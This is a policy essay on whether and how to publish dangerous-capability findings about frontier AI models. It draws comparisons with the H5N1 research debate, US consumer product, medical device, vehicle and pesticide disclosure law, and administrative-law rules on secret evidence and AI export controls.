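Such scores are easy to misread. The Beam report places its model among the best on the virology test, but the result covers only the 107 questions, out of 279, that don't need images. Its developers also used a test that focuses on pathogens that could be used as weapons, and they warn that the human scores come from questions matched to each expert's field, not from the whole test. Without these details, a reader would think the comparison with experts was more direct than it is.

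### Publishing results for a model that nobody can buy

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a safety report on Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release, the first time it had published such a report without releasing the model commercially. The company found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. It applied its filters anyway and judged the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". It concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with new weapons.

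The report also describes some of the evidence. In a trial of how much the model helps people plan a catastrophic attack, all the plans by biology PhD graduates had critical shortcomings. The model's own plans did too, but leading experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones. Readers learn roughly what the model's limits are, but not how to plan an attack.

Some of the most useful disclosures are about how a model was tested. A regulator would want this information, and attackers can't do much with it. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview did so well on many objectively scored tests that those tests could no longer measure its limits. The company therefore relied more on trends and on its staff's impressions, which it called "inherently subjective". Anthropic also discovered oversights late in the process that might have led it to underestimate the model.

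Anthropic was more guarded about hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They withheld the details of more than 99% of the flaws because the software's maintainers had not yet fixed them. They did explain a 27-year-old flaw that the maintainers of the OpenBSD operating system had already fixed.

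Waiting for a fix before publishing a finding protects people less than it used to. A published fix shows attackers which part of the program was faulty, and Mythos Preview could turn that into a working attack on its own. One such attack took less than a day and cost under $2,000. People who install updates late are therefore at risk even if nobody publishes the original finding.

Outsiders can also use published results to check whether a company is exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos model and cited some sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well in a range of hacking tests. Outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's claims this way if the results had been secret.

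### How the UK institute came to publish more

The AI Security Institute was quite cautious at first. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and planned to publish only selected results (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, presented two years of results as general trends and was not intended to compare particular models. The report left out the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

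In one study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for a virus experiment. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions compared with those who used only the internet. The meaning of that ratio depends on how many people succeeded without AI, because it could describe a rise from 2% to about 9% or from 20% to 54%. A test summary that gives only the ratio leaves out the success rate without AI, which is the number citizens most need.

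By April 2026 the AI Security Institute was publishing detailed scores for a named model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It also explains that the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the testers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Newspaper readers need that caveat to interpret the 73% figure, and publishing it gives attackers almost no help.

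The AI Security Institute's more recent work may be more useful to criminals. In the autumn the institute featured a finding that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but defenders learn from the finding roughly how long they have before an ability becomes available to everyone.

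Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot force companies to share their models. It therefore depends on their goodwill, and might soften or omit a result to keep that goodwill rather than to avoid helping attackers. A tester that cites security as its reason for withholding something may have this other motive.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

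Biologists have already argued over whether to publish a finding near the dangerous end of the scale. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread among people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication.

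In December 2011 the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details that would let someone misuse the work. It still wanted the public to know that H5N1 could gain the ability to spread between mammals. Nobody had known this for certain before the experiments, and it mattered for preparing for a pandemic.

The board reversed its advice the following March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives several reasons.

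After reading the revised papers, most members thought them less dangerous than they had before, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* quotes a statement from *Science* that Fouchier's virus had killed ferrets only when researchers put very high doses into their windpipes, not when the ferrets caught it through the air.

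The majority also saw more benefit in publication. New data on how the virus was evolving in the wild suggested that health officials might use the mutations to recognise dangerous strains. Members also worried that other countries would see the United States as hiding useful health information and cooperate less.

Finally, the board's original compromise of sharing the missing details with scientists who needed them proved impractical. Experts convened by the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, partly because of export rules, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). That left a choice between publishing the details and withholding them from almost everyone.

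Six members still thought Fouchier's paper would soon help someone misuse the virus, and doubted that the data would be of much use in existing surveillance. One of them, Michael Osterholm, alleged in a leaked letter that government officials had picked the agenda and speakers to get the board to change its mind. Outsiders could not easily judge the allegation, because some of the evidence was unpublished and the members had also received a classified briefing.

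Even the majority wanted Fouchier to omit any further information that would help someone make a virus both deadly and airborne. Both papers appeared by the end of June 2012. No known attack has used them, though that doesn't prove publication was safe.

The dispute suggests that experts who have read the same papers can agree to publish a frightening conclusion but disagree about whether to publish the method. It also suggests that governments should set up a system of controlled access before they need it. The board called for such a system in its March report, after the lack of one had helped force the decision.

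### Laws that require partial publication

California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They can do this in an ordinary safety report, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Another law firm, Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), says developers may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years.

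Larch's developer might publish the scores but leave out the kinds of request that still get past its filter. Under SB 53, it would have to tell readers that it had removed details of the filter's failures to protect public safety. Readers would then know that the filter sometimes fails, and they could ask an official or auditor to look into it. Without the explanation, they might not notice that anything was missing.

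The rule leaves a lot of room for argument. Trade secrets may have nothing to do with attackers, and a developer could describe a removed passage so vaguely that the description is useless. Andrea Martinez points out that developers also risk breaking a confidentiality agreement with another company if they remove too little, and breaking the law if they remove too much.

The European Union relies on public summaries. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Companies that sign the chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report on each model, and publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The summary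 describes the results and safeguards in general terms, and companies can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

Companies can avoid publishing a summary by deciding that it isn't "necessary" for the public to have one. They have an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although the AI Office has the full report and can disagree.

A third model is to publish thresholds but classify the assessment methods, and De Mooy's example is export controls. Companies exploit such thresholds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version that ran at 400. But anyone could compare the chip with the rule and see the loophole, and the department tightened the rule a year later. If the threshold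 had been secret, outsiders could not have pointed out the loophole.

A threshold for AI models could be harder to exploit if the test questions stayed secret. A developer would know the score it had to stay below, but could only estimate its model's score from its own tests.

### Proving later what someone knew earlier

Even when a finding has to stay secret, its holder can use a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital sealed envelope, to make the finding harder to lie about later.

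Suppose Larch's developer records the score of 62 in a file. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string, or find a different file that produces the same string. When the developer later releases the file, anyone can run it through the formula and check that the strings match. The developer therefore can't change the 62 to 42 or pretend that it learned of the score only recently.

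If outsiders can guess the wording of the file, they can try every score from 0 to 100 and see which one produces the published string. The developer therefore has to add a long random number to the file before applying the formula, then release that number with the file later. In symbols, the developer publishes *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *m* is the finding, *r* is the random number and *H* is the hash function.

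Carlini and colleagues used commitments for some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. They published strings of 56 characters and promised to release the matching documents once the disclosure process was over, no later than 135 days after reporting each flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged that a commitment proves nothing about a document's contents and that the files "could be empty".

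A dishonest developer could also commit to two files, one calling Larch safe and the other calling it dangerous, and later release whichever suited it, or neither. To prevent this, an overseer could read each file when the developer commits to it and set a date for its release. California could add a similar check to SB 53 by requiring developers to publish, with each redacted safety report, a commitment to the complete version. An investigator could then tell whether anyone had altered the complete version during the five years.

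Commitments can deter officials and companies from altering the record later, but citizens learn nothing new until the developer discloses the sealed finding, so commitments can't inform a debate that is happening now.

### Where publication becomes dangerous

For a test of general ability, only some details of the method seem dangerous to publish. Testers can usually publish the number of participants, the time allowed and the scoring rules, but they should be more careful with the prompts and tools that make a model more capable. They should normally withhold harmful outputs, and often the questions too. The decision about whether to publish scores is harder while a model is unreleased and worth stealing.

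Much less detail is enough to help attackers if the finding is itself a weakness, such as an unrepaired flaw or a way around a filter. In the encryption episode, Valsorda could infer which algorithms were probably weak just from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for. A finding's effect on real systems matters as much as its subject. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described in detail two other attacks on cryptography, neither affecting any system in use.

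Facts that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A criminal who reads that some models' filters fail on one kind of request doesn't know which model to use until another disclosure names it. Officials who approve each disclosure separately could miss this, so somebody needs to check new disclosures against what is already public.

The evidence for all these lines is thin. The Frontier Model Forum based its tiers on discussions among experts, and there seems to be no published study of whether criminals choose models by the scores in safety reports. Developers could check whether their filters block more harmful requests after a finding is published. New models and their safety reports usually come out on the same day, which makes their effects hard to separate, but a developer could publish some low-risk scores a month after the model's release and compare the harmful requests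 before and after publication.

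## What consumer product law requires companies and regulators to disclose

When a crib maker learns of a hazard, American law requires it to tell the government but not to warn the public immediately, and the law limits what the government can then tell parents. The rules for other products are more open. Supporters of disclosure sometimes argue that a chatbot is a product, like a car or a crib, and that AI companies should therefore have to reveal its dangers. American courts have not settled whether AI software is legally a product.

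### A duty to report and a duty to keep quiet

The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to protect people from dangerous products. The act covers most household goods, but not cars, food or medicines, which have their own regulators.

Section 15(b) of the act requires a company to "immediately inform the Commission" if it has information suggesting that its product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. In practice, that means within 24 hours. The company can't wait until it is certain or until somebody gets hurt, and CPSC staff advise companies to report "when in doubt."

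Section 6(b) deals with what CPSC can then tell the public. Suppose it wants to warn parents that a particular brand of high chair collapses. U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* sets out the usual procedure:

1. CPSC sends the maker a summary of the warning and gives it at least 15 days' notice, so that it can comment.
2. CPSC takes reasonable steps to make sure that the warning is accurate and fair.
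3. If the maker says a document is inaccurate and CPSC still wants to publish it, CPSC gives at least five more days' notice.
4. The maker can ask a federal court to block publication, and the court may do so if CPSC has not taken those reasonable steps.
5. If the maker wants its comments included, CPSC has to publish them with the warning.

The hazard reports that companies file under section 15(b) get extra protection from disclosure. CPSC can normally publish information from them only if it has begun a formal case against the product, accepted a settlement, obtained the company's permission, or published a finding that public health and safety requires quick disclosure. Congress added the health and safety exception in 2008. Congressional committees can see the reports, but section 6(b) still limits what CPSC can release to a journalist who files a freedom-of-information request. The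 Supreme Court decided this in 1980, as CPSC explains in a later notice.

These limits protect companies from false alarms. Someone reporting an accident may wrongly blame the product, and a mistaken warning could ruin a small manufacturer. But the protection depends on who reports the accident. The 2008 law also created a public database where parents, doctors and others can report injuries. If a parent reports that a high chair collapsed, CPSC can put the report online within weeks and name the maker, but the maker's own report of the same accident stays secret.

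### The Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play

In October 2009 Fisher-Price, a toy company owned by Mattel, began selling the Rock 'n Play, a sleeper that held a baby at a 30-degree angle. The company marketed it for overnight sleep, although paediatricians recommended that babies sleep flat on their backs. Before the launch it consulted one doctor, who was not a paediatrician, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021).

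Australia's consumer regulator privately warned Fisher-Price in 2010 that sleeping in the product went against accepted advice. The next year Canada barred the company from marketing it as a sleeper. In 2012 Fisher-Price learned that a 15-week-old baby had died in one. The committee found that CPSC, too, knew of deaths and injuries as early as 2012.

By February 2018 the CPSC had counted 17 deaths. One official wrote to a colleague, "Holy cow!" Fisher-Price told the agency that it knew of 14 deaths but denied that the product had caused any of them, pointing to other possible causes such as extra bedding.

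On May 31, 2018, CPSC warned the public that babies had died in inclined sleepers and told parents to use the restraints. It did not name the Rock 'n Play, which stayed on sale. The advice may not have been enough to prevent deaths. One report described a baby who suffocated after his parents put him on his back in the restraints, though Fisher-Price's head of product safety said police thought the baby might not have been restrained.

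In early 2019 CPSC mistakenly sent the magazine Consumer Reports accident data that still included the names of products and companies, which section 6(b) required it to remove. The agency asked the magazine to destroy the data, but the magazine refused. Consumer Reports linked at least 29 deaths to the Rock 'n Play and contacted CPSC on April 1 for comment.

That same day CPSC gave Fisher-Price 24 hours to comment on a warning that named the product, then published the warning on April 5. Fisher-Price first offered to stop sales and send owners a new warning label. CPSC insisted on refunds, and on April 12 the company recalled all 4.7 million sleepers.

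The committee concluded that the product might still have been on sale without the accidental disclosure. A CPSC official said that new deaths and early results from a study of inclined sleepers, which the agency had commissioned, also prompted the sudden action. The leak was therefore probably not the only cause, but the agency had known about earlier deaths for years and acted on the day the magazine called. CPSC's *Section 6(b) Information Disclosure* describes how staff now check such data twice before releasing it, which makes another leak less likely.

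The recall came too late to reach every home. According to CPSC's *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play as Tragedies Mount* (2023), eight more babies died in the sleepers after the recall, bringing the total to over 90.

### The Peloton Tread+

Peloton sold about 125,000 Tread+ treadmills in the United States between September 2018 and April 2021, and for most of that time the regulator, CPSC, knew very little about the problem with them. From December 2018, Peloton received reports of people and objects being pulled under the rear of the machine, according to the charges in CPSC's *Peloton Interactive, Inc* (2023). The company began moving a warning label and considered adding a guard, but did not report the problem to CPSC.

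On March 3, 2021, Peloton learned that a six-year-old had died under a Tread+. It reported to CPSC the next day. By then there had been more than 150 reports and 13 injuries, including broken bones.

Later that month Peloton itself announced the child's death. On April 17 CPSC used the health and safety exception to tell families with small children to stop using the machine. Section 6(b) required CPSC to include Peloton's reply in the same press release, so parents also read Peloton's claims that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading" and the treadmill was safe. CPSC mentioned only 39 incidents in the warning, far fewer than had been reported to Peloton.

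Peloton and CPSC announced a recall on May 5. In a statement published by CPSC (2021), Peloton's chief executive, John Foley, apologised for the company's first response.

In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a penalty of $19,065,000 without admitting that it had broken the law (CPSC, *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty*, 2023). About $16 million was for late reporting, and the rest was for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. The late-reporting penalty comes to about $128 for each treadmill sold, and each treadmill cost more than $4,000. Refunds probably cost the company more than the penalty did. CPSC still enforces the duty to report, and in August 2026 it announced a similar penalty for another treadmill maker (CPSC, *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*, 2026).

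CPSC issued its warning about 28 months after the first Peloton reports, but it had the company's report for only the last six weeks of that period. Most of the delay occurred because Peloton did not report to CPSC when the law required it to.

### Whether section 6(b) caused the delays

Robert Adler, CPSC's acting chairman in 2021, used the Peloton recall to attack section 6(b), complaining in a CPSC statement that the agency often had to negotiate with companies for weeks before it could warn anyone. Alan Schoem replied in the trade publication Product Safety Letter that CPSC already had the power to warn people sooner about both the Tread+ and the Rock 'n Play. Adler (2021) answered in *Section 6(b)* that the provision was "worse than a gag order" and could lead to deaths.

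Peter Feldman, a commissioner who later became acting chairman, sides with Schoem. In *CPSC Proves Once Again that Section 6(b) is not a Gag Rule* (2023), he points out that the agency can publish a warning in as little as 24 hours if it finds that public health and safety require it. He counted 25 warnings issued without the company's agreement in the previous two years, but few if any from 2013 to 2016, when the same law applied.

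Feldman is right about what the law permits, since CPSC gave Fisher-Price only a day's notice once it had decided to act. But the law also affects how much evidence officials want before they decide, because they may face a lawsuit and have to publish a retraction if they wrongly name a product, and usually face neither if they say nothing about a dangerous one. In 2018 CPSC thought it did not have enough data to call the Rock 'n Play a substantial hazard, but a parent who had seen the list of deaths might have stopped using it without waiting for more data.

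The number of warnings therefore depends heavily on who runs the agency. CPSC (2026) reported a record number of warnings issued without companies' agreement during Feldman's first year in charge. The agency had also dropped a proposal to change its disclosure rules (CPSC, 2025), so more timid leaders could go back to disclosing little.

California already applies a similar mix of rules to frontier models. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. It also exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, so the public may learn that an incident occurred but not which model was involved.

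### Medical device reports outside the public database

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Surgeons and engineers search it to find out which devices fail. Starting in 1997, the FDA let some manufacturers send the agency summaries of well-known problems instead of filing individual reports in the database. Manufacturers still had to report deaths in the public database.

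The reason was workload, not security. A small team was reading thousands of nearly identical reports every month. Jeff Shuren, who ran the FDA's medical device centre at the time, says in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency granted 108 of these exemptions and that the programme helped reviewers concentrate on new dangers.

Most doctors didn't know that the programme existed. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the FDA had received reports of at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. In 2016, the public database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the hidden database contained nearly 10,000. After a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski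 searched the public database and found nothing. When he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old reports on June 21 (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). KFF Health News counts 5.7 million reports, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the number above 6 million. The FDA had held the stapler reports for years but began reviewing stapler safety only after journalists revealed the programme. It tightened its oversight of staplers in 2021.

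Doctors took the small number of reports in the database as a sign that staplers rarely failed, so a database that only seemed complete was worse for them than none. A government that published test results for some AI models and hid the worst ones could mislead people in the same way. A former FDA official told KFF Health News that the list of exempted devices was public when the programme began, but by 2019 the agency would not provide a complete one.

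### Published crash tests and confidential warnings about cars

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whose published crash tests ABC News contrasted with the handling of AI, is freer than CPSC to name a dangerous product. According to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, David Friedman, a former acting head of NHTSA, credited that freedom for the recall of millions of deadly Takata airbags.

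NHTSA publishes less about what happens to cars after people buy them. In 2000, after Firestone tyres failed on Ford Explorers and killed many people, Congress told the agency to collect early-warning data from manufacturers. NHTSA publishes the manufacturers' figures on deaths and injuries but withholds its data on warranty claims, customers' complaints to manufacturers, and field reports, in which dealers and others describe faults. The withheld data often contain the earliest signs of a problem.

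NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information*, a 2007 rule, treats data such as warranty claims as confidential under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. The government also cited that exemption to withhold its messages about trusted partners. The worry about competition is reasonable, because a rival could use warranty claims to work out which parts are failing and what the repairs cost, but drivers would want that information too.

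Self-driving cars are probably the closest thing to a frontier model that NHTSA regulates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) objects that companies can still withhold three parts of a report: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the software was meant to handle, and the description of the crash. When all three are missing, researchers can count the crashes but can't tell whether the software caused them.

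### Pesticide studies that companies have to share

Pesticide law is much more open. Since 1978 the public has been able to obtain the methods and results of safety tests on any pesticide registered for sale in the United States, including tests of its effects on people and wildlife. The manufacturing process normally stays secret. The Environmental Protection Agency also can't give the data to multinational pesticide producers, which might use it to get their own products approved abroad.

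Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such tests and argued that the government was taking its property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. But it held that Monsanto had no claim over data submitted after the 1978 rules took effect, because the company knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. From 1972 to 1978 the law had promised to keep trade secrets confidential, so the government might have to pay compensation if it disclosed secrets Monsanto submitted in those years.

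Congress could therefore probably require publication of some risk findings as a condition of selling future models. It would have to be more careful with findings that developers have already handed over under the June order, which offers confidentiality. The power has other limits. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand.

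Europe's rules changed after a dispute over glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had refused to release unpublished industry studies to a researcher and to four members of the European Parliament. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals. Under EU law, the public interest in information about emissions into the environment automatically outweighs a company's commercial interests. Normal use of glyphosate releases it into the environment, so the court held that studies of its effects counted as information about emissions.

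The EU adopted a new transparency regulation three months later. Since March 2021, EFSA has had to publish the studies that support an application without waiting for a request. A company can ask for particular details, such as a manufacturing process, to be kept secret if it shows that publishing them could seriously harm it. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study, which makes it much harder for them to hide unfavorable results.

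AI regulators could copy the notification rule without publishing any test scores. If developers had to register each dangerous-capability test before running it, an official or auditor could ask what happened to any test that never appeared in a safety report.

### Whether AI software is legally a product

The Consumer Product Safety Act applies to an "article" that people use at home, at school or for recreation. It is unclear whether a chatbot on a website counts as an article. Most of the recent argument has been about product liability, a separate body of law that lets people sue when a defective product hurts them. A court could treat a chatbot as a product in a lawsuit without giving the Consumer Product Safety Commission any power over it.

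The best-known American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued Character Technologies, which ran the service, and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, let most of the claims go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in the chatbots' messages. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed this early ruling.

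The distinction between design and ideas predates chatbots. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and ruled against two people who had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. If a model gave a criminal instructions for an attack, a judge might compare the instructions to the encyclopedia, or might treat the weak filter that failed to block them as a design defect.

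The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or for failing to warn of foreseeable dangers. The risk of losing such lawsuits would give developers a reason to disclose dangers, though mainly to the people who use their models.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, covers software, including AI, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence it holds. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

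The court can protect trade secrets during the case, so the injured person may learn about a danger that the public never hears of. Lawsuits in the United States also often end without the public learning of the danger. KFF Health News describes a man who lost a lung after a surgical stapler malfunctioned. He sued the manufacturer and settled confidentially.

### Defects, crimes and what carries over to AI

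Product law mostly deals with products that fail and hurt their users. A frontier model that finds security flaws for a thief may be working as its developer intended, and the thief's victim may never have used it.

Car theft is a closer comparison than cribs. In 2022, videos spread online showing how to start certain Hyundai and Kia cars without a key, which was possible because the companies had left out a common anti-theft device. By February 2023, NHTSA had counted at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the thefts. The companies offered free software updates for about 8 million cars. Several state attorneys general wanted a recall, but NHTSA did not order one and described the thefts as criminal conduct for the police to handle. Because of the publicity, owners bought steering-wheel locks and teenagers learned how to steal the cars.

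The EU's directive is better suited to such cases, because a company remains liable for a defective product even if somebody else's act contributed to the damage. A developer with a badly made filter might have to compensate someone hurt by a criminal who used the model. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose network criminals had taken over would have to sue under another law.

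The duty to report to a regulator would carry over to AI more easily than any other part of product law, because attackers learn nothing from a report that stays confidential. Congress could not simply copy section 15(b), though, because a model can be dangerous without having a defect. A law for AI would have to specify which abilities or test results developers must report. Its penalties would also have to be large enough to deter companies much richer than Peloton.

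Public warnings that name an AI model need more care than the warning about the Rock 'n Play infant sleeper did, because describing a model's weak safeguards can help criminals, while nobody could use the sleeper warning to hurt a baby. A developer can also fix or switch off a model on its own servers within hours, whereas millions of sleepers stayed in people's homes after the recall. A short period of secrecy therefore makes more sense for a model on the developer's servers than it did for the Rock 'n Play, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

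The disclosure rules for pesticides would suit the scores and general methods of most dangerous-capability tests. The main argument against publishing these is often commercial, and legislators have already decided for pesticides that the public's interest in seeing safety data outweighs a company's wish to keep it from rivals. Attack prompts and harmful outputs could stay secret, as a pesticide's manufacturing process does.

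## Whether a rule or ban can rest on secret evidence

American law usually requires an agency that restricts a product to show its evidence. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in June 2026, it published none. It may not have had to, because Congress has exempted the power the department used from most of the usual requirements.

### The duty to publish the data behind a rule

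The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules. Suppose an agency wants to stop developers from selling any model that scores above 60 on a hacking test, except to vetted customers. It normally has to publish the proposal, invite public comments, consider them, and publish the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call this process notice and comment. A developer can ask a court to strike the rule down as "arbitrary or capricious", and the agency must then show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made.

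Nobody can say much about a limit of 60 without knowing why the agency chose it, so courts have required agencies to publish the studies and data they rely on.

The duty goes back to *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a case about pollution limits for new cement plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had relied partly on tests at existing plants, and manufacturers got the details only after it had adopted the limits. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the limits back to the agency. It objected to rules based on data that is, to a critical degree, "known only to the agency" (quoted in Brooker, 2020).

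Four years later, another appeals court applied the same reasoning to a food safety rule. The Food and Drug Administration had required fish smokers to heat their fish enough to prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. Nova Scotia Food Products said the heat would ruin its whitefish. The court refused to enforce the rule against the company, partly because the agency had never disclosed the scientific data behind it.

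The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted to let companies send broadband signals along power lines, and amateur radio operators feared interference. The FCC decided the risk was low, relying partly on its own field tests. About two months after issuing its rule, it released five studies with passages blacked out. In *American Radio Relay League v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008), the D.C. Circuit held that an agency can't rely on part of a study and hide the rest, and it ordered the FCC to release the missing passages, according to Courthouse News.

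Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, agreed to the order only because precedent bound him. In a separate opinion, he wrote that he did not think *Portland Cement* was consistent with the act's text or with a 1978 Supreme Court decision that told judges to stop inventing procedures the act does not contain. The text requires an agency to announce "either the terms or substance of the proposed rule" or the issues involved, and it does not mention data. Brooker notes that some law professors share his doubts. Kavanaugh has sat on the Supreme Court since 2018, which could abolish the duty. The best reply to him is the practical point that a judge can't tell whether a limit of 60 is arbitrary without seeing what supports it.

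None of the agencies in these cases argued that its data would help an enemy, so the cases don't settle what happens when an agency does.

### Foreign affairs and export controls

Notice and comment does not apply to rules that involve a "military or foreign affairs function". In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, tried to extend this exception to efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border. Lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to decide for themselves what the exception covers. The exception would be hard to apply to a rule about which models American companies may sell to Americans.

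The government barely needs the exception for export controls, which limit what people can send or disclose to foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these controls from notice and comment and from ordinary court review, with a few exceptions. The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how little review remains. Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, in western China. The Commerce Department accused it of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, whose members generally cannot receive American exports. The company denied the accusation and sued.

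The court refused to block the listing. It explained that Changji could win only by showing that the department had broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. An ordinary mistake about the law's meaning or the facts would not be enough. The judges considered such a claim very unlikely to succeed, and said that they also owe the executive extra deference on national security.

Courts do not always defer this much on national security. *Contrary to National Security*, an article about the Entity List, contrasts that list with the case of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed Xiaomi as a Chinese military company under a different law, which left ordinary court review in place. Part of the evidence was an award that a Chinese ministry had given Xiaomi's founder. A federal judge found the evidence too thin and blocked the listing in March,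 and the department dropped it in May.

### The letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department can also impose an export control on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect at once and, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, avoids the delay of notice and comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, and it does not publish them. The public could read the June 12 letter to Anthropic only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

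Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the risk of the models reaching such services as his reason, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the letter covered foreign nationals of every country and did not explain how a foreign intelligence service would use the models.

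It is also unclear whether letting a customer abroad use a chatbot counts as an export, because the customer receives only answers and the model stays on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

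The department's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which a foreign lab asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access may therefore let the lab copy some of the model's abilities. The Harvard essay still calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat each exchange as a release of the technology. Rozenshtein thinks the government had at least a plausible legal framework, though he finds the facts unclear.

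A court might never have had to choose between these readings, because under *Changji* a challenger would have had to find a clear prohibition from Congress, and the department's past opinions do not count as one. Few people inside the government had to agree to the decision, either. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

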